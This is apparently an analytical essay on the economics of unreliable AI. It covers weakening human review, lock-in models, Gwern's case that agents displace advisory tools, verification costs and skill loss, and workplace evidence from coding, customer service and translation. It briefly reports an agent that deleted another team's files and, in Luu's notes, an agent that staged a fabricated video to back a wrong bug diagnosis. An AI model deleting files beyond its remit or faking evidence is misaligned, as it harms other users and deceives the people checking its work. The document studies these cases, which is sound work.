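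A nominal check can be worse than none if it persuades a court or the public that somebody has examined the decision. The reviewer may also take the blame for errors they had no time to find. Setting a minimum review time would help only a little, because people can carry out a required task without paying attention, as Bainbridge observed of operators who had to keep written logs.

Reviewers also need the authority and information to disagree with the system. In the extracts from the Commission's report in Self Employed Australia, a whistle-blower alleges that Robodebt staff were not allowed to check its results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. If so, the system had people in the loop, but they could not use the evidence most likely to reveal a mistake.

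The Commission's own recommendations concentrate on making errors visible. It proposed that where government services use automated decisions:

- people affected should have a clear way to seek a review
- departments should explain in plain language on their websites how the process works
- independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms
- the government should consider creating or expanding a body to monitor and audit such systems

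Better notice and easier appeals can lead deployers to check more without prescribing how much. Suppose that four fifths of victims complain instead of one fifth, and that half of those who complain still recover their full losses. The deployer's share of the losses rises from 10% to 40%, and its checking threshold falls from 10% to 2.2%. It would spend nearly eight minutes checking each output of the AI that errs in 10% of tasks, and 22 errors per 1,000 tasks would go uncaught instead of 100.

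Appeals still require the victim to do some work, and people in the most trouble may be the least able to do it. An outside audit does not depend on the victims. If a system were wrong in 10% of cases, an auditor who examined 30 randomly chosen decisions would have a 96% chance of finding at least one error. Checking them carefully, at 23 minutes each, would take less than twelve hours. A regulator that published the results and could suspend a failing system would give the deployer a reason to find the errors first.

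## How an unreliable system spreads and becomes hard to remove

A regulator can suspend a failing system without much disruption only while people or a rival system can still take over its work. Gabriel thought a worse design would be very hard to dislodge once it had spread. Economists have modelled part of that process, though they disagree about how often it leaves buyers with an inferior product. A firm that runs AI may also lose the people who used to do the work, a danger Gabriel had no reason to consider.

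### Gabriel's sequence

Gabriel called Unix and C "the ultimate computer viruses". He expected a worse-is-better system to go through three stages:

1. It spreads, because it is simple enough to run almost anywhere and does enough of what people want.
2. Its users learn to expect less. Programmers who worked in C got used to giving up some safety and convenience in return for speed and modest demands on the machine.
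3. Its large body of users creates pressure for improvement, and the system goes from about half of the right thing to about 90%.

Gabriel illustrated the last stage with compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. In 1987 Lisp compilers were about as good as C compilers, but many more experts wanted to improve the C ones. He predicted that by 1995 the world would have a good operating system, Unix, and a good programming language, C++. Most personal computers in 1995 ran Microsoft's systems instead, but descendants of Unix now run most servers and phones.

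The second stage hinders the third, because people who have stopped noticing a fault do not press anyone to fix it. Developers will therefore tend to fix the faults that still annoy paying users. With AI, they will probably improve speed and fix obvious blunders before they fix subtle errors that affect people other than the user.

### Arthur's model of increasing returns

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) modelled how an early lead can become unbeatable when technologies improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. He showed that a market can end up in lock-in, where users stay with a technology because leaving is costly, even if a better one exists.

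Suppose an early system is worth 5 to its first user and a better one is worth 8, and every thousand users add 0.5 to the value of whichever system they choose. If both launched on the same day, every buyer would choose the better one, but it takes longer to build. If the early system has 4,000 users when the better one arrives, it is worth 7, and newcomers still choose the better one. If it has 7,000 users, it is worth 8.5, so newcomers choose it and its value rises further. The better system would be worth 11.5 with the same 7,000 users, but nobody gains by being the first to use it, because the first user would get only 8.

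The early system therefore needs a lead of more than 6,000 users, which is the difference in quality (3) divided by what each thousand users add (0.5). If users have learned to expect less and value the extra quality at 2 instead of 3, a lead of just over 4,000 is enough.

In Arthur's model, two kinds of buyer arrive in random order. Suppose half of all firms value a cheap system at 8 and an accurate one at 5, the other half have the opposite preference, and each firm that adopts a system adds 0.5 to that system's value. At first, each arrival is equally likely to move the cheap system's lead up or down by one. The mathematical note *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives the lead at which one system wins for good. In this example, once a system leads by seven firms, every later firm chooses it, including those that would have preferred the other.

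Each system has a 50% chance of winning if they start even, and the market locks in after 49 firms on average. If the cheap system starts four firms ahead, its chance rises to 79%. Even an observer who knew every buyer's preferences could not predict the winner, because the outcome depends on who happens to arrive first.

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, Arthur (1983) shows when lock-in does not happen. Rival technologies share the market if each becomes less attractive as it spreads, as hydroelectric power does when the best dam sites run out. They can also share it if the gains from wider use eventually level off. After lock-in, a small subsidy for the losing technology has no effect, but a large one may drive out the winner.

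In the worked case, the necessary subsidy grows quickly. Suppose the better system's owner pays each newcomer just enough to choose it, until it can compete without the subsidy, and existing users of the early system don't switch.

| Users of the early system | Its advantage in value to a newcomer | Newcomers who need a subsidy | Total subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 17,000 | 5.5 | 11,000 | 30,250 |
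| 27,000 | 10.5 | 21,000 | 110,250 |

The early system has nearly four times as many users in the last row as in the first, but displacing it costs more than 400 times as much.

### How often inferior products win

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis concluded in *Path Dependence* (1998) that lock-ins to inferior products are "rare or nonexistent" in private markets.

Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the lesson of a table in Arthur's article. In the table, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B is worth 4, but with 100 adopters A is worth 20 to each and B is worth 34. Buyers who compare only the opening values choose A and become locked in. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that buyers often look ahead. People bought CD players when most recordings were still on vinyl, because they expected more music to be released on CD. B's owner can also offer early discounts,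 and can afford larger ones than A's owner because B will eventually be worth more. For lock-in to be a mistake, somebody has to know that B is better and yet fail to profit from it.

They add that B must also gain more from each adopter than A does, because otherwise A would never have been the wrong choice. They see little reason why rival technologies should differ in this way. This objection doesn't apply to the example of the early system with 7,000 users, because both systems gain at the same rate and the better one loses only because it arrives late.

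Foresight also helps less in that case. If 10,000 newcomers all chose the better system, it would be worth 13 to each of them. If they joined the 7,000 people already using the early one, they would each get 13.5. The better system wins only if the existing users move too, since all 17,000 would then get 16.5. Moving is worth 3 to each existing user. If retraining staff and converting records cost more than that, keeping the inferior system is the sensible choice. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, count keeping an inferior system as a market failure only when people could have known about a better arrangement and reached it at an acceptable cost, but didn't.

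Their strongest evidence comes from the examples other economists had used to prove lock-in. Most claims that the Dvorak keyboard is better than the standard QWERTY one go back to its inventor, August Dvorak, who also supervised the US Navy study that people cite in its favour. The Betamax video format went on sale about two years before RCA began selling VHS machines in America in 1977. VHS outsold it within months, so Betamax's head start did not protect it. Product tests at the time found no clear difference in picture quality. Broadcasters, who edited tapes and rarely exchanged them with households, went on using Beta.

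The history of the personal computer fits both accounts. Apple's Macintosh had a graphical interface that needed about fifteen times as much computing power as the text commands of Microsoft's DOS. When memory and processors became cheap, Microsoft added much the same features to its system. Gabriel would recognise a worse product that spread first and improved later, while Liebowitz and Margolis see buyers who waited until the better interface was worth its price.

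This is good evidence that buyers seldom stay stuck with a product that harms them. It is much weaker evidence about AI errors that fall on other people, because in all these cases the buyer used the product. None of the people MiDAS accused of fraud had chosen it. Liebowitz and Margolis were less confident about laws and governments, which people cannot easily leave for a competitor.

### Entry from the low end

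A worse product can also win without increasing returns. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the business scholar Clayton Christensen described companies that enter a market with a cheap, inferior product, sell it to the least demanding customers and then improve it.

His best-known example is steel. Small mills that melted scrap could at first make only low-grade steel, which was good enough for the bars inside reinforced concrete. The large steelmakers earned little on those bars and were content to give them up. The small mills improved and then took the markets for more profitable products too. At each step the large companies acted reasonably, because their best customers wanted better steel and paid more for it.

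In Christensen's account, the cheap product wins demanding customers only after it has become good enough for them. An established law firm might similarly let an AI service take its simplest contracts and keep the difficult ones, until the service could do those too. Unreliability would then be temporary, whereas in Arthur's model a system may keep its market without ever catching up in quality. But Christensen's account is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because many cheap, poor products never improve enough to leave the bottom of the market, and histories rarely cover them.

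### Cheaper models in 2026

Some American companies now use Chinese models with downloadable weights, which any firm can adapt and run on its own computers. Airbnb uses Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer service. In April, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote to Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, quoting his explanation that Qwen was "fast and cheap". The committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation Into National Security Risks* (2026) says a model in the coding tool Cursor was reportedly built on one from Moonshot, another Chinese developer. The investigation later extended to the delivery company DoorDash. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* warned against leaving American firms to choose between expensive or restricted American models and Chinese ones.

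Choosing a model for its speed and price is a worse-is-better decision only if a more expensive model would make fewer mistakes on the same job. Airbnb's customers may not notice any loss in quality on routine questions.

Airbnb's choice of Qwen is also evidence against strong lock-in to the early leaders, since OpenAI had a long head start and an enormous number of users. One firm's use of a model does little to make that model more useful to another firm, so the increasing returns are weaker than for a telephone network or a video format. They come mainly from revenue that pays for better models, and from the software and staff experience that build up around a product.

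Lock-in may be stronger inside each firm, because a firm that switches models has to rewrite its instructions and establish the new model's error rate, which took 352 clean audits in the earlier example.

A model's low price can matter less than the cost of its errors and of checking its output. Suppose a task costs 50 cents on a larger model and one cent on a smaller one. If nobody checks the output and each error costs the firm $100, the smaller model saves money only if its error rate is less than 0.49 percentage points higher. If each error costs $1, that margin rises to 49 percentage points. If a reviewer who costs $0.60 a minute checks the output, one extra minute spent on the smaller model's draft wipes out the saving. Very cheap models therefore suit work in which errors cost little or a program can detect them.

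### From advice to action

Competition may also change what firms let an AI system do. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous technology writer Gwern argues that systems which only give advice will lose to systems that act. Gwern was answering Holden Karnofsky's proposal for a safer "tool AI", which would recommend actions for a person to approve and carry out. Karnofsky compared it to Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car.

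Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about computer speed. If one step takes half the time, making everything else instantaneous at most doubles the speed. Suppose an AI system needs nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person needs one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves 10% of the time. Once the system needs only one second, the person accounts for 60 of the 61 seconds, and a competitor with no human approval is 61 times faster. A firm may then prefer an AI that is worse in other respects because it acts without waiting for approval.

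His example is high-speed share trading, where a firm that waited for human approval would always trade later than its competitors. In 2012, faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour, and the firm had too few people in the process to stop the losses quickly. Gwern also mentions chess played by people with computer help. At first, strong human players chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes decided many games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

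The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to examine, run experiments and decide how long to think should learn more than one that only answers questions. It adds that an agent should never do worse than a tool because it can always decline to act, but this assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. In Gray Swan's tests, an agent tidying shared storage deleted another team's files. A tool that only recommended the deletion would have done better.

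One reply to the argument about intelligence is that developers build most of a model's ability by training it to predict a fixed body of text, then add a thin layer to turn it into a chatbot or an agent. On this view, even an agent's ability comes mostly from the tool inside it. That described the models of 2023 well. Developers have since put much more effort into training models through trial and error, which supports Gwern's argument, though models still begin by learning to predict text.

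The economic argument depends on how much speed is worth. Amdahl's law limits how fast a firm can make one decision, but a firm can still make ten times as many decisions with ten times as many reviewers. A trading firm gains nothing from extra reviewers because its opportunities disappear within a fraction of a second. A client who expects a contract next Tuesday loses little if a lawyer spends two hours reading it first. In that case, the incentive to remove the lawyer is to save the wage, and its strength depends on the cost of errors, as in the earlier examples.

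Firms can also choose partial oversight, in which a person sets spending limits, approves only irreversible actions and inspects a sample of the rest. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together may slow or stop the change, but expects that "the pressure will always be there". The German managers still rated human review at more than 4 out of 5 in 2026, which shows that this pressure had not yet prevailed in their firms, though presumably few of them competed in markets where milliseconds matter.

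### Falling automation costs and slow-moving verification costs

A firm that wants to keep human reviewers needs people who are good enough to do the job. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, published in February 2026 by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, argues that automation will make such people scarcer as the need for them grows. The simplest version of their model ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and gives each task two costs:

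- cost to automate task i = i / K
- cost to verify task i = w × t / S

K, the computing power and knowledge available to AI, grows quickly, so the first cost falls quickly. In the second formula, w is the checker's wage, t is how long a mistake takes to show up, and S is the checker's experience. A programming error may appear in milliseconds, but a bad investment in a new company may take years to become apparent. Experience helps because an expert can often foresee a failure, but people gain experience slowly.

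A firm automates a task if the cost of automating it is below the human wage. It can afford to verify the task if the cost of verifying it is below its budget for checking. These two conditions divide work into four zones. The last two columns of the table use invented figures. At first, AI can cheaply do 40% of tasks, and people can afford to verify half of all tasks, whether or not AI can do them. Later, K has doubled and S has halved. The verifiable share falls from half to a quarter, assuming the times that mistakes take to appear are spread evenly enough.

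| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Share at first | Share later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 20% | 20% |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 20% | 60% |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 30% | 5% |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 30% | 15% |

AI can now do twice as much work, but the amount of that work people can afford to verify has not grown. The runaway risk zone, which is the work AI can do but people can't afford to verify, has tripled. Catalini and his co-authors expect firms to use AI for this work anyway, because the firms keep the savings while other people bear part of the damage.

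The paper's formula probably overstates the cost of verification for tasks where mistakes can stay hidden for a long time. It counts the reviewer's wage for that whole time, adjusted only for experience, but nobody pays a reviewer for ten years to judge a ten-year forecast. The paper justifies this by treating the delay as a period in which the reviewer remains responsible for the outcome. That makes sense for an investor with money at stake, but less so for an editor who can check a claim against its source in an afternoon.

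Experience may also save less money than the formula implies. If skilled checkers become scarce, their wages may rise faster than their speed, so a better checker would cost more per task. Checkers also help to replace themselves, because an expert's corrections to an AI's draft can become training data that makes the same task cheaper to automate. The paper calls this the codifier's curse. An expert who refuses to cooperate gains little if another with similar knowledge accepts the job.

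### How expertise disappears and how slowly it returns

The model's most distinctive prediction concerns the juniors who would have learned from the work that AI takes over. The paper calls their absence the missing junior loop. In its simplest form, experience changes each year by

T_m + T_sim − dS

where T_m is the share of people's time spent doing measurable work, the kind that AI can take over. T_sim is the share spent on deliberate practice, such as simulations, and d is the rate at which experience fades or leaves with people who retire. If nothing else changes, experience settles at (T_m + T_sim)/d.

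Suppose people spend half their time on such work and experience fades by 10% a year, so that S is 5. A firm then gives most of the work to AI, and its staff spend only a tenth of their time on it. After ten years, the firm returns to the old arrangement.

| Year | What the firm is doing | Experience, compared with the start | Cost of verifying a task, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hands most of the work to AI | 100% | 1.00 |
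| 5 | AI does most of the work | 69% | 1.46 |
| 10 | Returns the work to people | 49% | 2.02 |
| 15 | People do the work again | 69% | 1.44 |
| 20 | People do the work again | 81% | 1.23 |
| 26 | People do the work again | 90% | 1.11 |

After ten years of automation, a firm's staff would need about sixteen years to regain 90% of their original skill. If they spent all their time on the work and on practice, they could reach 90% in about three years, but they would have no time to supervise AI or do anything else.

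In the early years of automation, the firm would notice little wrong. Its wage bill would fall at once, while the cost of verifying each task would rise by less than half over five years. Most of its experienced staff, who learned the job before the firm adopted AI, would still be there.

Lost expertise also raises the error cost at which a firm would switch from unattended AI back to human work. In the earlier example, a firm without reviewers would switch back if an escaped error cost more than $875. Suppose that after ten years of automation, its staff are out of practice and need about twice as long for the task. Human work would then cost about $36 instead of $18, and the firm would return to it only if an error cost more than about $1,800. If the staff also made mistakes in 3% of tasks instead of 2%, the threshold would be about $3,600. At 4%, they would be no more accurate than the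 AI, so the firm would not return to human work whatever an error cost.

This kind of lock-in does not need Arthur's increasing returns, because the alternative has become worse, even though the AI system may not have improved since the firm bought it. This lock-in also weakens Liebowitz and Margolis's reassurance. A household could replace its Betamax with a VHS recorder in an afternoon, but a firm cannot hire people with ten years of experience that quickly unless someone else has kept training them.

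The paper proves that these results follow from its equations, but it assumes the most important parts. It takes the wage, the budget for checking and the growth of computing power as given. It also assumes that people do less of the routine work as AI becomes more capable, which leaves out the possibility that cheaper services create enough demand to keep juniors busy. It doesn't estimate how fast experience fades, so the 10% in the table is only an illustration. At 5% a year, both the decline and the recovery would be slower.

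The most doubtful assumption is that people learn nothing from checking the AI's work. The equation for experience leaves out time spent supervising AI. Suppose the firm's staff spent the freed 40% of their time reviewing the AI's work, and learned half as much per hour as they would by doing it. Experience would eventually settle at 60% of its original level instead of 20%. Staff might learn less than that, since watching a machine did not maintain the skills of Bainbridge's factory operators. But a junior lawyer who has to find and explain the faults in an AI's contract is doing more demanding work than those operators, and may learn more from it.

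The direct evidence is thin. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whom the paper cites, estimate a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to replace work, while employment was stable or grew where they mostly used it to assist with work. This fits the missing junior loop, but the fall in junior hiring may have other causes, and employment figures do not measure skill.

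In a study of robotic surgery, Matt Beane found that robots left trainee surgeons with less to do in the operating theatre. Losing this routine work obstructed their training, though some found unofficial ways to practise.

The paper's main remedy is to replace the lost work with deliberate practice, which AI could make cheaper by generating realistic cases. Under the table's assumptions, people would need to spend 40% of their time doing or practising the work to keep their experience at 80% of its original level. If AI left only 10% of their time for real tasks, the firm would have to pay them to practise for another 30%. This would use up a large part of the wages it hoped to save, and the benefit would go to whichever firm employed those people later.

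## What happened in programming, customer service and translation

Skills take years to fade, so it is too early to measure most of that loss. But programmers, call-centre workers and translators have used fallible AI long enough to show how much labour it saved, how quality changed, and whether buyers accepted the result.

### A slowdown among programmers in early 2025

In the best-known trial of AI at work, AI increased the labour needed. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects (METR, 2025). The developers listed 246 issues, such as bugs to fix, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Issues took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it was making them faster, and their estimates of its effect were wrong by about 40 percentage points.

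Lijo reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how it is measured. The first figure averages the proportional changes, so a short issue counts as much as a long one. The second compares total hours, which should matter more to a firm that pays by the hour. If AI cuts one hour-long task to 30 minutes and stretches another to two hours, the halving and the doubling cancel out in the first measure, but total time rises 25%, from 120 minutes to 150.

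Neither figure is precise. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 19% ran from 2% to 39%, and a method suited to small samples gives an interval that just includes zero. Nobody did the same issue both with and without AI, so the share of issues on which AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%. Developers also spent longer fixing AI-assisted work after review, 14.9 minutes per issue compared with 9.7 for work done without AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

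These results come from tests of early-2025 tools. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

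Other methods give much larger figures. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as a dashboard that is nice to have but adds little to the project. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed before, reported the smallest gains in value.

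METR (2026) also examined records of seven staff members' work with a coding agent and estimated that they finished the assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. It treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people choose to give an agent the tasks it does well.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues usually review before merging.

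The company reached that level in ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. They estimated that AI had raised output by about 46% by April 2026. Two other methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though these probably understate a gain that grows with use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and took roughly nine months to double.

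The developers' spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 a month each. That is about $19 per pull request, which is little compared with a programmer's pay. The bigger burden fell on reviewers, because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests to review but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
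| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that people commented on rose by about two thirds, because there were so many more pull requests. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. A manager who counted only human reviews would have seen an improvement, even though the company had relaxed its checks.

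Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. But reverts mostly reveal faults that somebody notices quickly, not code that works but is hard to change. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times, and the available records do not show whether the bugs were old or came from new AI code.

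The revert rate may have stayed flat because the AI became reliable enough on routine changes that skipping review was sensible, or because faults are building up that nobody has found yet. Ten months of data is not enough to tell which.

Open-source projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, so it may come from a few very active people. For the most heavily automated group, which the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%. Only about half of this group's pull requests received a review even in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI does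 not fully explain the low rate.

### Replacing reviewers with tests

Some programmers think human review was never the best way to find bugs. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes Centaur, a processor company that did not review code by default. About 1,000 machines ran tests day and night, mostly on randomly generated inputs, for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. The company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu is therefore comfortable releasing AI-written code that nobody has read, as long as the tests are good enough.

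This is one engineer's experience, but it fits the earlier case for mechanical checks. Such checks can take a lot of work, and Luu estimates that Centaur spent 55% of its effort on testing. A firm that drops human review without a similar investment in testing saves labour but lacks the protection that testing provides.

Simply asking the AI to write the tests doesn't work either. Luu found that models wrote poor tests, and that even their random tests missed basic cases unless a person directed them. One agent blamed the wrong change for a bug, then produced a convincing video of the bug appearing after that change, which it had staged in an artificial browser environment.

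### From code to finished software

Even reliable code is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

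| Measure of output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The increase in releases is a useful improvement, but much smaller than the transformation someone would infer from counting lines of code.

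The explanation Demirer and colleagues propose is that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. In their model, each stage needs both the output of the stage before and human effort, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, of 0.25. If both inputs have equal weight, this gives

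output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code then raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26% unless people also did more.

A firm can avoid this limit by removing the human step, as Gwern expected. The company whose output doubled partly removed it.

The extra software has not attracted much use. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, sharply in some stores and only a little in others. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four, and more apps failed to attract even a modest number of users. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet.

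App stores also leave out software that businesses buy or write for themselves. If someone has an AI write a small program that only they will use, it may be very useful to them without appearing in any of these figures.

### The cost of maintaining more code

Programs need repairs and updates for as long as people use them. In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, the programmer James Shore argues that this maintenance can cancel the benefit of writing code faster. He assumes that each month of coding creates ten days of maintenance in the first year and five days in every later year. A team with those costs spends more than half its time on maintenance after about two and a half years.

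Maintenance work is the amount of code multiplied by the work needed to maintain each unit. If AI doubles the amount of code and each unit is as hard to maintain as before, maintenance work doubles. If AI-written code is also twice as hard to maintain, the maintenance work for new code quadruples. In Shore's simulation, a team that adopts AI in its fourth year loses its gain in speed after 19 months in the first case and after 5 months in the second. To keep the gain, a team that writes code twice as fast needs code that takes half as much work to maintain.

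Shore measures how much time a team has left for new work, which makes the first case look worse than it is. The team slows down partly because it has already built more. In a simpler version of the model, a month's worth of code always needs five days of maintenance a year, and a developer works 250 days a year. One developer can then maintain at most 50 months' worth of code, with no time left to write more.

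| | Code in use after 5 years | After 10 years | Most that one developer can maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 months' worth | 45 | 50 |
| AI doubles output, same maintenance per unit | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| AI doubles output and maintenance per unit | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| AI doubles output and halves maintenance per unit | 70 | 91 | 100 |

With unchanged maintenance costs, the developer who uses AI reaches the same limit sooner and always has at least as much working software as one who doesn't. AI does lasting damage only in the third row, where the code is harder to maintain. The figures assume that nobody retires old code and that AI doesn't speed up maintenance. If AI halved the time for all maintenance, the result would be the same as in the last row, and Shore accepts that this would also solve the problem.

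There is little evidence yet on which row is closest to the truth. At the company with the doubled output, AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This is consistent with AI being better at writing new code than at maintaining old code. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain the difference, and code written in 2025 is too recent to have become hard to maintain.

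### Klarna's replacement and partial reversal

In customer service, customers judge the work immediately. The Swedish payments company Klarna made the best-known claim to have replaced service staff. In February 2024, it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two thirds of its customer-service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents. The company said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that problems were resolved in less than 2 minutes, down from 11.

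The figure of 700 measured workload, not dismissals. Klarna outsourced much of its customer service and shrank its own staff largely by not replacing people who left. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had boasted of using AI to cut its headcount by more than a thousand.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human. He said Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality". According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, the company was testing a group of remote workers who could log in when they wanted, much like Uber drivers. It hoped they would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents.

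The lower quality and the earlier report of equal satisfaction could both be true, though they are hard to reconcile. An assistant that takes two thirds of chats probably takes the easier ones, such as questions about a refund. If its score on these chats only equals people's average score, people might have scored higher on the same chats. An average can also hide a small group of customers with serious problems who cannot get past the chatbot.

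Klarna kept using AI under the new policy, though many headlines described it as a retreat. Less than two weeks after the interview appeared, March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski had clarified his remarks. By that November, the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). If the savings cover the whole period since the launch, they come to roughly $45,000 for each year of an agent's work.

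In November 2026, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* announced another AI assistant that would find and buy products and handle customers' personal errands through WhatsApp and iMessage. Klarna had changed its mind about whether customers should be able to reach a person, but it was giving AI more work.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a smaller decision more completely. In July 2025, it said that it no longer needed 45 customer-service workers because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union challenged the cuts at Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August, the bank apologised, admitted that its assessment had been wrong and said that the jobs were not redundant. It let the workers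 keep their jobs, move to another role or leave.

The bank's own figure could not have justified the cuts. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week provide 1,710 hours of labour. Cutting 2,000 calls would save that much labour only if the average call took 51 minutes. If calls took ten minutes each, the bot would have saved the work of about nine people.

The bank overestimated how much labour the machine saved, and it could have made this mistake even if the machine had never made an error. It announced a partnership with OpenAI in the same month as the reversal, so it had not turned against AI.

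### Where the change lasted

The largest announced replacement came from Salesforce, an American software company. In September 2025, chief executive Marc Benioff said it had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling about half of its customer conversations, with satisfaction scores similar to those for human staff. The company moved some workers to other jobs. Salesforce sells these agents to other businesses, so it has a strong interest in reporting success. But its customers mostly ask about software that it documents in detail, which should suit a chatbot.

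Other firms have kept people in the conversation. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, AI tools cut the time that advisers spend on each case by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). At that rate, an adviser could handle 2.8 times as many cases. To issue a discount code, an adviser used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes, and now types a request. Much of the saving comes from avoiding clumsy software. The adviser still supervises the AI, and checking takes almost no effort because the adviser can see at once whether the right code has appeared.

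The best measured evidence also concerns AI that assists workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied about 5,000 support agents whose employer gave them an AI tool that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled resolved about 30% more and did better work, while the most skilled gained little speed and did slightly worse work. Quality can fall even when an expert reads every message, if the expert follows mediocre suggestions.

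There is no reliable count of how many replacements firms have reversed. In a 2025 survey by Orgvue, a company that sells workforce-planning software, 39% of business leaders said they had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those said they had made wrong decisions about those redundancies. Leaders who regret redundancies don't necessarily rehire, and Orgvue benefits if firms think such decisions need more planning. Fortune cited an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the return it had promised, though a project that falls short may still be worth keeping.

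### Correcting machine translations

Translators have worked with fallible machines for much longer than programmers or call-centre staff. Google launched its free translation service in 2006, and much better systems based on neural networks followed in 2016. Translation agencies responded with post-editing, in which a machine produces a draft and a translator corrects it. Light post-editing fixes only what would mislead the reader, while full post-editing should make the result as good as a human translation.

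Correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch can save a good deal of labour. Mirko Plitt and François Masselot (2010) timed twelve translators at the software company Autodesk and found that they translated 74% more text per hour on average when correcting machine drafts, though individual gains ranged from 20% to 131%. The texts were software manuals, which are repetitive and literal, and Autodesk had trained the system on its own earlier translations.

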